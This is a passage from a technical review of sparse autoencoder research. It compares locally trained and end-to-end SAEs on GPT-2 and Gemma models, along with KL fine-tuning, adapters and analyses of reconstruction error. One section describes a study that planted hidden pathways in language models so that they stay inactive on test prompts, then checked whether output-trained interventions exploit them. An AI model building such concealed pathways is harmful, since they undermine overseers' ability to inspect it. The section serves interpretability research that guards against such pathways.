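Later papers that use the method as a baseline often replace the penalty with TopK, so KL divergence is the whole loss. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) both do this. The second also trains a version on the predictions for tokens after the altered ones. Without the penalty, the wrong feature in the example no longer gives a lower loss, but nothing in the loss rules it out.

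### The output gap on GPT-2 small

The main experiments use the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small's twelve layers (layer 6, counting from zero). Braun and colleagues used ReLU encoders and a range of sparsity penalties, and trained each SAE on 400,000 stretches of web text of 1,024 tokens each. They chose most of the design to suit the local SAE and reused it for the other two, so any bias in the comparison probably favors the local SAE.

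For closer study, they picked three SAEs that degrade the model's predictions by roughly the same amount. A feature counts as live if it activates at least once across a sample of 500,000 tokens.

| SAE | L0 | Live features | Added cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Pure end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The pure end-to-end SAE does as well as the local SAE while using 40% as many active features. The downstream SAE does slightly better than both and uses about half as many active features as the local one.

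Braun and colleagues also compared the SAEs at equal L0, and between 50 and 300 both kinds of end-to-end SAE added less than 45% of the loss that the local SAE added. The researchers chose the upper limit to stay well below the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the lower limit because the added loss climbs steeply when L0 falls below about 50.

They also trained SAEs near the start and near the end of the network. The next table pairs SAEs with roughly similar L0, shown in brackets after the added loss.

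| Layer | Local | Pure end-to-end | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The new objective removes about 60% of the added loss at layer 2 but only about a third at layer 10, though the end-to-end SAEs at layer 10 also have somewhat fewer active features. This fits Picozzi's finding that sensitivity is less uneven near the output, which leaves less for the new objective to improve.

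End-to-end SAEs took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as local SAEs, depending on the layer. At layer 6, the local SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes on one GPU and the end-to-end SAEs about 11 hours 20 minutes. The slowdown was largest at layer 2, where the gradient has to pass back through most of the network.

The local SAE might have caught up if it had received as much computation. Braun and colleagues tested this by enlarging the local dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 features and by doubling the training data to 800,000 stretches of text. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and added loss. We would expect this if the objective were the main problem. It also makes a shortage of features or data an unlikely explanation at this scale, though a much larger dictionary might still help.

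The counts of live features are weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of live features for every type of SAE and, up to a point, barely hurts performance. The downstream SAE also had much larger gradients during training than the local one (averaging 3.27 at layer 6, compared with 0.12). Some of the downstream SAE's advantage in live features may therefore come from optimization rather than a better choice of features.

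The same pattern appeared in a model with one million parameters trained on simple children's stories, but most of those runs compared only the local and pure end-to-end SAEs. Both models are tiny by current standards.

### The activation error grows

The pure end-to-end SAE has a small output gap but reconstructs the activation poorly, partly because its reconstructions are too short. Braun and colleagues divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation, leaving out the first token of each text. At layer 6, the average ratio was 0.92 for the local SAE, 0.56 for the downstream SAE and 0.31 for the pure end-to-end SAE. A reconstruction with 31% of the right length has a squared error of at least about 48% of the activation's squared length, even if it points in exactly the right direction.

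Such short vectors do little harm because of layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer. In Gurnee's check, too, shortening the true activation without changing its direction had almost no effect on the predictions. Since smaller feature activations reduce the sparsity penalty and normalization undoes most of the damage, shrinking the vector can lower the training loss. Some damage remains because later layers add outputs of roughly normal size to a residual stream that is now too short.

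The first token is an extreme example. Its activation, one of the massive ones described earlier, has a length of around 3,000 at layer 6. The local and downstream SAEs reproduce this length almost exactly, while the pure end-to-end SAE reduces it to 11% of the original.

Shrinkage explains only part of the end-to-end SAEs' reconstruction error. Both also reproduce the direction of the activation much less accurately than the local SAE, although the local SAE in this comparison has around twice as many active features. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained far more of the variance, but the ordering of the three SAEs stayed much the same.

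The two end-to-end SAEs differ in their effect on later layers. Inserting the pure end-to-end SAE moves the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than inserting the local SAE does. The downstream SAE keeps them about as close as the local SAE does in the last few layers, and is clearly worse only in the layers nearest to it.

An end-to-end SAE can leave out information that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues traced one example at layer 10, where activations vary most along a direction that almost coincides with the massive activation of the first token. The downstream SAE reproduces the component along this direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at the others (0.262). To test whether this loss matters, they replaced the component in the original model, at every token but the first, with its value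 from an unrelated text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest for any of the 30 directions of largest variance.

The local SAE reproduces the same component faithfully. It also has a cluster of 593 features that point partly away from this direction, in a region of the dictionary where the downstream SAE has 2. Few of the 593 share an obvious theme. This is a real instance of the two-feature example from the previous section, with part of the dictionary used for a direction that hardly affects the output.

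### Geometry, seeds and readability

A dictionary with a smaller output gap would be of little use if its features were arbitrary or harder to interpret, so Braun and colleagues examined both possibilities.

Local SAEs tend to split one general feature into many specific ones with similar directions. To measure this, the study took each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The average was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the downstream SAE, and 0.166 higher than in the pure end-to-end SAE. In one region of the layer 6 dictionaries, the local SAE has separate features for "led by", "stop by", "Posted by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE has features that respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. For words that open a new idea, such as "However" or "Moreover", one region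 has 67 local features and 3 downstream ones. But in a region devoted mostly to the marker between documents, the downstream SAE has 48 features and the local SAE has 2.

Pure end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds reach nearly the same L0 and added loss but learn quite different features. Local and downstream SAEs learn similar features across seeds. Braun and colleagues conclude that many different sets of features can produce the same output distribution.

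Some of this freedom comes from the loss itself. If the later layers ignore a direction, adding a component along it to a feature changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the loss doesn't determine how much of that direction the feature contains. Penalizing squared error at the same layer or at later ones removes much of this freedom.

Local SAEs, which are trained on squared error, can also be unstable across seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of these SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on summed activations were more stable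 than TopK ones. All three SAEs that Braun and colleagues compared were of this ReLU type, so the extra instability of their pure end-to-end SAE is real.

Not every disagreement between seeds is serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the squared-error loss. Deleting the features that almost never reappeared under another seed did much less damage than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also spanned much the same subspace in each run, so the runs seemed to divide that subspace into features differently. Disagreement is more worrying in the pure end-to-end SAE, because if most of its features change with the seed, the ones that change must account for a good part of the prediction.

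To measure how readable the features were, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write explanations of about 200 features per SAE, each based on five strongly activating examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used each explanation to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the accuracy of the predictions gave a score. At similar L0, the downstream and local SAEs had indistinguishable scores. At similar added loss, the downstream SAE scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and by 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The local SAEs in that second comparison had about twice as many active features, which may fully explain the higher scores. At the least, the downstream SAE's efficiency did not lower its scores on this rather crude measure.

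Braun and colleagues tested the SAEs on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence patterns. GPT-2 small normally prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject, and they measured how much of this preference remained when they inserted each SAE. All the SAEs kept most of it, but no type was consistently best. For example, with layer 6 SAEs of similar L0, the downstream SAE kept 79% of the preference in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", compared with 93% for the local SAE and 101% for the pure end-to-end one. (More than 100% means that the altered model preferred the right form more strongly than the original did.) An SAE with a smaller output gap on average text does not necessarily give a better account of every task.

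### Another route to the same output

The most serious objection to end-to-end training is that, because the SAE is trained with gradients from all the later computation, it may find vectors that lead the later layers to the right prediction through a computation that the original model doesn't perform on that text, or doesn't perform at all. The features would then describe a different way of producing the output from the one GPT-2 uses. The downstream terms are meant to answer this objection. Karvonen likewise attributes the poor reconstructions of KL-only training to the existence of several plausible activation paths.

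The larger errors in later layers and the disagreement between seeds both suggest that this happens with the pure end-to-end SAE, but neither proves it, because the later layers might carry along differences that play no part in the computation.

In the example with the activation (2, 0), the wrong reconstruction differs from the right one by (−2, 1). This difference does not affect the output, so it appears to be the kind of error that end-to-end training is supposed to allow. Whether such an error matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain that a change can be harmless to claims about the output and still alter what an intermediate layer computes, which can make a claim about that layer wrong.

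To test how readily optimization finds such routes, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) added hidden pathways to language models, designed to stay inactive on every test prompt. The paper studied distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two prompts so that the model's answer changes in a chosen way. Like a pure end-to-end SAE, this method is trained on the output alone. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways, provided the pathways showed up as unusual activity in single units.

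In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, which supports the idea behind the downstream loss. But the penalty failed when Liu and Chen barred the method from the directions that carry the real signal. This suggests that a downstream penalty can steer training toward those directions only if the method is able to use them. A dictionary with too few active features might have a similar problem.

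They also looked for the problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single units outside their normal range, so obvious shortcuts may be rare there. The check could miss shortcuts that combine units in abnormal ways while each unit stays within its normal range. Since none of these experiments involved SAEs, they show only what output-trained methods are prone to.

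Braun and colleagues answer the objection with the downstream SAE, which is about as efficient as the pure end-to-end SAE and keeps later activations about as close to the originals as the local SAE does. This seems a good answer to the claim that end-to-end gains come only from changing the computation in later layers. It doesn't show that the computation is the same, because two activations can be close in squared error and still differ in a small component that matters.

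Braun and colleagues also consider Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Earlier studies used added loss to judge SAEs, and end-to-end training optimizes much the same quantity. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for performance directly.

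That reply defends the training goal, but Goodhart's law concerns whether a measure is still good evidence once it becomes the goal. A low added loss is informative for a local SAE because training never targeted it. It is much less informative for a pure end-to-end SAE, whose poor later activations show that a low added loss no longer indicates what it does for a local SAE. The downstream SAE is also trained to reduce later-layer error, so a low error there is weaker evidence too. The remaining independent evidence for the downstream SAE is its stable features and readability scores, which are encouraging, and the grammar test, which is not decisive.

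### Features that move the output less

If end-to-end training selects features that matter to the output, moving an activation along one of them should change the model's predictions more than moving it along an ordinary feature. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with the SAEs that Braun and colleagues released. They chose a live feature that was not active anywhere in the text, added its direction to the activation at increasing lengths, and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens.

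The experiment compared a local SAE (L0 of 30.9), a pure end-to-end SAE (L0 of 27.5) and a downstream SAE (L0 of 31.4). The pure end-to-end features had the weakest effect. Downstream features also had less effect than local ones for short pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes got longer.

The result surprised Lee and Heimersheim. They suggest that pure end-to-end features have less effect because the features are spread more evenly over all directions, as the lower similarity between neighboring features indicates. GPT-2 responds weakly to evenly spread random directions, so features that resemble those directions would also have weak effects. Lee and Heimersheim call this a possible unintended consequence of end-to-end training, but they are unsure how far it applies to the downstream SAE.

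Normalization may also contribute, although neither study tests this. The pure end-to-end SAE shrinks the whole vector to about a third of its length, and the next layer scales it back up. One unit of a feature therefore has roughly three times the effect in the shortened reconstruction that it would have in a full-length activation. This means the SAE can produce strong effects with small feature activations, even if the model is not especially sensitive to the feature directions. Lee and Heimersheim added the features to full-length activations, where they don't get this larger effect.

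They also warn that equal L0 may be the wrong basis for comparison, because end-to-end SAEs explain more at the same L0. Features had stronger effects in sparser SAEs of every type. Matching the SAEs by added loss would compare the end-to-end SAEs with a local SAE that has many more active features, each with weaker effects, which could narrow or reverse the difference.

The test doesn't contradict the smaller output gap. KL training optimizes only how well the sum of the active features leads to the right prediction. It doesn't constrain what a feature does when someone adds it to a text where it would never occur. The finding does weaken the stronger claim that the network is especially responsive to each end-to-end feature.

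The same study gives direct evidence that end-to-end training changes the direction of the errors. Lee and Heimersheim scaled each SAE's error to different lengths. For local SAEs, the KL divergence rose much as it did for random directions with the covariance of real activations. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. (Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.) End-to-end training, unlike training on squared error, therefore puts errors in directions that barely affect the output, but only while the errors stay below a certain size.

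### Two gaps

At layer 6 and similar sparsity, pure end-to-end training reduces the added loss by 57% but makes the activation error much larger, so whether the reconstruction gap has shrunk depends on which of these measures we use.

This matters for the argument from the gap to Smolensky's thesis. One version of its premise is that sparse features cannot reproduce the network's states. End-to-end SAEs neither weaken nor strengthen that version, because they reproduce the states worse than local SAEs do but were not trained to reproduce them. Another version is that sparse features cannot reproduce the network's behavior without loss. End-to-end SAEs do weaken this one, since around half of the loss in the middle of GPT-2 small came from how the dictionary was trained. The remaining loss, about 0.10 to 0.12 at roughly 40 active features, could still come from the sparsity limit, the form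 of the dictionary or the network.

Neither version quite fits the thesis, which is mainly about how one state leads to the next. Matching only the output is too lenient a standard, since the network can reach the same output through different intermediate states. Exact agreement at the SAE's own layer is too strict, because it counts differences that no later step uses. Comparing activations at later layers is a reasonable compromise. By that measure, the downstream SAE is about as accurate as the local SAE in the last few layers, with 37 active features instead of 69. Squared error at one layer is therefore an inefficient objective even if the goal is to capture the network's internal states as well as its predictions.

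## How much of the gap a short change of objective removes

Braun and colleagues trained their local and end-to-end SAEs separately from the start, so the two kinds ended up with different features. Changing only the loss of a nearly finished SAE measures more directly how much of the output gap comes from the objective. In 2025, Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for most of the run, then added KL divergence to the loss for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra cross-entropy loss.

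### Fine-tuning on both losses

Call the squared error S. The loss in the second phase is

L = ½ (S + α · KL), with α = S / KL

Training recomputes the weight α for every batch and has to treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. (Otherwise α · KL would simply equal S, and the KL divergence would have no influence.) The gradient is then

∇L = (S/2) · (∇S/S + ∇KL/KL)

so a 1% reduction in the squared error counts exactly as much as a 1% reduction in the KL divergence.

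A fixed weight would need separate tuning for each SAE, because the squared error was anywhere from 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence. Setting α to that ratio also keeps the loss equal to S, so for a ReLU SAE, the sparsity penalty from the first phase still has roughly the right strength in the second.

Karvonen compared this method with full end-to-end training on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia SAE had 16,000 features with 80 active per token, and the Gemma SAEs had 65,000 features with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order at the same constant learning rate, so data and learning rate can't explain the difference.

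On Pythia-160M, the fine-tuned SAE did slightly better than the end-to-end one and took about half the time to train. On Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning did at least as well as end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active features. With 20 it did worse, and the SAE had not fully converged. With 160, training on squared error alone already did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better, and fine-tuning improved on that.

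The result at 160 means that end-to-end training doesn't reach the lowest output loss possible with an output objective. An SAE trained on the output for the whole run should have an output loss at least as low as one trained without it, unless its objective is harder to optimize. Karvonen suggests that squared error is the simpler objective and is good enough when many features are active.

Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs also differ from those of Braun and colleagues. His minimize the KL divergence plus the squared error at the SAE's own layer, a term that neither of the earlier losses contains. So fine-tuning matches his version of end-to-end training, but not necessarily the original ones. The extra term probably has little effect on validation loss, though, since that loss was virtually the same when Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE on KL divergence alone, while the squared error was much worse.

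A smaller output gap did not reliably make the features more useful. Karvonen ran SAEBench, whose tests measure, among other things, how well single features detect a known concept and whether changing some features can alter one fact about a city without altering others. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved clearly on both of these but got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Fine-tuned TopK SAEs changed less, and partly in the opposite direction. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout scored notably lower on several tests despite a similar cross-entropy loss.

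### One error with several fixes

Karvonen also tried cheaper corrections on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 80 active features. One of them leaves the SAE as it is and adds a linear correction to each reconstruction:

y = x̂ + U V x̂

U and V are narrow matrices, so the correction has low rank and can only add a few directions. Another correction passes x̂ through a small two-layer network and adds the result. Each of these two corrections achieved roughly 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half of it.

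After fine-tuning, the linear correction and the small network brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error have a common source of error that is easy to correct.

For the linear correction, the lack of any further gain is weak evidence. If dᵢ are the feature directions, zᵢ their activations and b the decoder's constant, then

(I + UV) x̂ = Σ zᵢ (I + UV) dᵢ + (I + UV) b

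The right-hand side is another decoder with the same active features. Fine-tuning alone can reach any such decoder, so the linear correction can add little. The small network is better evidence because a decoder can't reproduce it exactly.

The equation also helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of poor training. If a decoder already has the lowest possible squared error, no linear correction can lower it further, because the corrected decoder is just another decoder. Any gain in the output must then come from accepting more squared error in exchange for a smaller KL divergence. So if the first phase brought the decoder close to its optimum, this part of the gap comes from the objective rather than too little training.

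The linear correction leaves every feature's activation unchanged and still gets about 60% of the gain. On this SAE, fine-tuning therefore seems mostly to repair the directions and lengths with which the decoder writes features back, rather than the choice of features. This suggests that the harm from squared error is somewhat different here from the earlier two-feature example, where it selects the wrong feature. A longer run might also replace features, and 25 million tokens may be too few for that.

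### Fitting the model to the dictionary

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark froze the SAE and made small changes to the language model instead. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which replace a weight matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are narrow matrices. Training adjusts only A and B to reduce the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the adapted model's predictions with the SAE inserted.

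Training low-rank adapters on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap on the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and the adapters had not finished converging. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. This fits Karvonen's results, because a low-rank change to the first weights applied to the reconstruction has much the same effect as a low-rank change to the reconstruction. The average loss fell, but the loss on 37% of tokens rose.

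These adapters come after the SAE, so they change how later layers process the reconstruction but leave the reconstruction and its activation error the same. The experiment therefore shows that the reconstruction contained useful information that the original layers could not use in that form. The smaller gap is measured on the adapted network, so it does not show that these features describe the original network any better. For example, an adapted layer might learn to infer a missing feature from others that usually accompany it, which the original layer never had to do.

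Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted model computes its output differently from the original. With the adapters, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than without them. This is reassuring, but as with the downstream SAE, close activations don't prove that the computation is the same. Chen and colleagues also argue that anyone who inserts an SAE is already studying an altered model, and that the adapters bring it closer to the original. This seems a good defense of using the combined system as a tool, but a claim about the original network has to hold for the original weights. The adapted models were measurably different even with the SAE removed. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, fell from 70.0% to 68.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

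The objective's share of the gap can be estimated without changing the model. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than placing adapters in every layer of the model, and much better than placing them only after the SAE.

### What the other 50% to 80% contains

It would be a mistake to assign 20% to 50% of the gap to the objective and the rest to the network. The objective's share is

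(G_S − G_out) / G_S

where G_S is the output gap after training on squared error, and G_out is the smallest output gap that any loss could achieve with the same number of features, the same L0 and the same data. Fine-tuning can't get below G_out and may stop well above it, as it did with 20 active features. The measured share is therefore best read as a lower bound.

The rest of the gap depends partly on settings that fine-tuning keeps fixed, such as dictionary size and L0. Neuronpedia's page for one public SAE with 16,000 features, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists a loss of 3.05 with the SAE inserted and 2.94 without it. If Karvonen's range applied to this SAE, fine-tuning would reduce the gap from 0.11 to between 0.06 and 0.09. A larger dictionary or a higher L0 might reduce it further. In Chen and colleagues' Gemma Scope experiments, SAEs with fewer active features or smaller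 dictionaries started with larger gaps. After adaptation, the gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 across all the sparsities, dictionary sizes, layers and models they tried.

Some of the remaining gap also comes from imperfect training. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares a modified training method with the standard one on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. At the same L0, the modified method explained more variance and recovered more of the cross-entropy loss at every dictionary size tested, from 4,000 to 65,000 features. So even squared error is higher after standard training than it needs to be for a dictionary of the same size and sparsity. This gain may overlap with the gain from KL fine-tuning, so the two can't simply be added.

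The rest of the gap includes error that fine-tuning failed to reach, and error from imperfect optimization, the dictionary's limits and perhaps the network itself. Several corrections give a similar gain and then stop improving, but we can't tell from this how much of the remaining error comes from the dictionary's limits and how much from the network.

The estimate also depends on how the output gap is measured. Karvonen's 20% to 50% refers to cross-entropy, and KL divergence can behave quite differently. In an extreme example, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (*ScopeSAE*, 2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.2-1B that reads, for each token, the layer that matters most to the prediction. With this SAE inserted, the model's cross-entropy loss was 0.20 lower than the original model's, although its predictions were far from the original ones. Fine-tuning only the decoder, on squared error plus KL divergence,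 cut the KL divergence by 80% but raised the loss to 0.07 above the original model's. The two measures should agree better for ordinary SAEs, but they may still give different percentages for how much of the gap is removed.

### Why the earlier estimate was higher

In the middle of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end SAE added 57% less loss than the local SAE at similar sparsity, a larger reduction than any in Karvonen's range. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

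- **Sparsity penalty.** The end-to-end ReLU SAEs of Braun and colleagues could lower their penalty by shrinking the reconstruction, whereas TopK SAEs have no such penalty to avoid. Karvonen also suspects that ReLU SAEs have more to gain from KL training because the penalty distorts their features.
- **Length of training.** An SAE that trains on the output from the start can learn different features. A short second phase mostly adjusts the features that are already there.
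- **Model and layer.** The local SAE in GPT-2 small had hundreds of features near one direction that hardly affected the output, at least in layer 10. Other models may have less waste of this kind.

The squared-error term in Karvonen's loss is a less likely explanation, since removing it did not improve the validation loss. The two studies differ in all the other respects at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes. For TopK SAEs on newer models, Karvonen's range seems the better guide.

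Both figures also compare output gaps at a fixed number of active features. The objective looks more important if we compare feature counts at roughly the same output gap, where the pure end-to-end SAE needed only 40% as many active features as the local one. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference with decomposition methods other than SAEs. They used four standard methods to split the activations of seven language models into components, and trained a mask to keep as little as possible.

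| What the mask preserves | Share of components kept | Normalized activation error | KL divergence, relative to the original loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.9% |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 2.0% |

The mask trained on predictions keeps about a tenth as much as the other mask and hardly reconstructs the activation, but changes the predictions only slightly more. The comparison is not exact because its KL divergence is larger. Bernas and colleagues also used one mask for all inputs and tested only one token per text, so the ratio does not apply to SAEs.

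### Newer and larger dictionaries

Google DeepMind has since used Karvonen's method on larger models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned "a select few" of these dictionaries with the loss

L = (S + α β · KL) / (1 + β)

which is Karvonen's loss when β is 1. A larger β gives the KL divergence more weight. They do not report how much the output gap shrank, so this work shows that the method is practical at that scale but does not provide a new estimate of the objective's share.

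Another result on a Gemma 3 model supports the idea that a simple linear correction can remove much of the gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero. Without training, this replacement had a high KL divergence and a larger activation error than predicting the mean. They then applied a single linear map to its output, trained on squared error and KL divergence together. The KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, although the activation error remained much higher. Adding further terms to the correction reduced the activation error but not the KL divergence. A similar linear map might help transcoders too, so the result is better evidence about the correction than about whether neurons are better than transcoders.

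Training on the output becomes riskier when several dictionaries are in the model at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLP layers of a 67-million-parameter model with transcoders trained on KL divergence. The transcoders can take as input either activations altered by earlier transcoders or the clean activations of the original model. When training and testing used the same kind of input, the best transcoders added 0.32 to the cross-entropy loss with altered inputs and 0.18 with clean ones. When the kind of input differed, the added loss was between 1.6 and 3.5.

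Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on altered inputs had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP. Transcoders trained one layer at a time could not learn this. They added 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted alone, but 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together. The features of KL-trained transcoders also varied more between random seeds, with an average similarity of 0.44 between matching features, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained on squared error.

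Karvonen's estimate doesn't have this problem because he inserted one SAE at a time. But when several dictionaries are fine-tuned together, part of the improvement may come from errors that cancel rather than from better features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a loss that should discourage this. Besides the KL divergence and the squared error, the loss includes a "bridging" term, computed by running activations from the model with transcoders through the remaining layers of the original model, and vice versa. Each transcoder therefore has to work with original layers as well as other transcoders.

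## What the leftover error contains

Fine-tuning on KL divergence leaves half or more of the added loss in place, and we can't identify the source of what remains from the loss alone. The error vector is more informative. If the dictionary is too small, its errors should resemble the structure it already represents, only rarer. If the encoder is poor, the errors should shrink when a better one chooses the features. If the network contains something that sparse features can't express, neither a larger dictionary nor a better encoder should help much.

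### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tried to predict the errors of 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. One predicted the error vector e = x − x̂ from the activation x, and the other predicted the squared length of e.

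They summarize the regressions as explaining about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, but the figures vary a good deal between SAEs, from 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector and from 70% to 95% of the variance of its squared length. Shi and colleagues add that the figure for the vector is an average over its dimensions, so it is not exactly a share of the total squared error.

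A linear readout can sometimes predict a squared length, even though squared length is not a linear function. Suppose that an activation contains the direction (1, 0) at strength 2, the direction (0, 1) at strength 3, or both. The readout 2x₁ + 3x₂ gives 4, 9 and 13 in the three cases, which are exactly the squared lengths. The same approach works for an error made up of a few nearly perpendicular directions that the dictionary lacks, though only approximately if their strengths vary. We would therefore expect the error's length to be predictable if the dictionary were missing ordinary directions. Predictability doesn't prove that missing directions are the cause, because a direction that marks a difficult kind of text, such as computer code, could predict large errors of any kind.

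Engels and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Except in the first few layers, the activation predicted the error's length much better than token identity, the number of active features, the activation's length or the model's loss did. The regression also wasn't just correcting reconstructions that are too short. If it were, its predictions would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

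Larger SAEs also fail on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted most of the variation in a larger SAE's errors. The prediction was less accurate when the two SAEs were very different in size.

### Three parts of an error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of directions yᵢ with strengths wᵢ, plus a dense remainder. The remainder could be noise, nonlinear structure or anything else that doesn't fit into a few dimensions. An SAE with m features learns approximate versions ŷᵢ of the m most common directions and estimates their strengths as ŵᵢ. The error then has three parts:

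e = Σ wᵢyᵢ (unlearned, i > m) + dense(x) + Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) (learned, i ≤ m)

The last part is the introduced error, which the SAE creates by giving directions it has learned the wrong strength or a slightly wrong angle.

The regression should help to separate these parts. If x is (2, 3) and the dictionary has a feature only for the first direction, the error is (0, 3), and a linear map that keeps the second number predicts it perfectly. If the dictionary has a feature for a direction, but with a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the error is 0 at strength 0, 0.5 at strength 0.5 because the feature stays off, and 0 again at strength 2. No linear function fits all three values. The authors therefore hypothesize that the predictable, "linear" part of the error consists mostly of unlearned directions and dense structure, and the unpredictable, "nonlinear" part mostly of introduced error.

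This sorting can misclassify error in both directions. If an SAE shrinks every activation by a tenth, the resulting error comes from the SAE but counts as linear. Unlearned directions that overlap with learned ones may not be linearly recoverable, in which case they count partly as nonlinear error.

Researchers tested the method on artificial activations, using an SAE's reconstructions because all their directions are known. They ran these through the SAE again with some of its features switched off to imitate a smaller dictionary. They added noise to the input to represent dense structure, and noise to the output to represent introduced error. Their estimates correlated closely with the true amounts (0.98 and 0.90). However, the output noise was unpredictable by design, and real introduced error might be predictable. The method also failed on artificial activations built from random directions.

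### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues compared the linear and nonlinear parts in three ways.

- **Predictable length.** The squared length of the nonlinear part was notably harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned directions.
- **A second SAE.** For one SAE whose error divided about equally, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained and the one trained on the nonlinear part 59%. An automated test rated the features from the linear part about 5 percentage points more interpretable.
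- **Effect on the output.** Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's cross-entropy loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The differences in the second test are small and come from a single SAE. The third test shows that the nonlinear part affects the network's predictions. But it can't establish whether the SAE or the network is responsible for it, because correcting an SAE's mistake should improve the predictions just as much as restoring something the SAE never represented.

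The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ most clearly in how they change with dictionary size. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, at a fixed L0, the linear part shrinks as dictionaries grow, while the nonlinear part stays at roughly the same share of the activation's variance. This holds on individual tokens as well as on average. Allowing more active features reduces the nonlinear part. At the four other layers tested, the nonlinear part also seems to fall somewhat as dictionaries grow, although few SAEs were available there. We therefore can't assume that nonlinear error stays constant with dictionary size throughout a network.

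### Dictionaries that are too small

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features, the fitted share of unexplained variance is 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of features. This works out as follows:

| Features | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% |
| 131,000 | 25% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 19% |

By this fit, the smallest dictionary's limited size accounts for about 12 of the 31 percentage points of its activation error.

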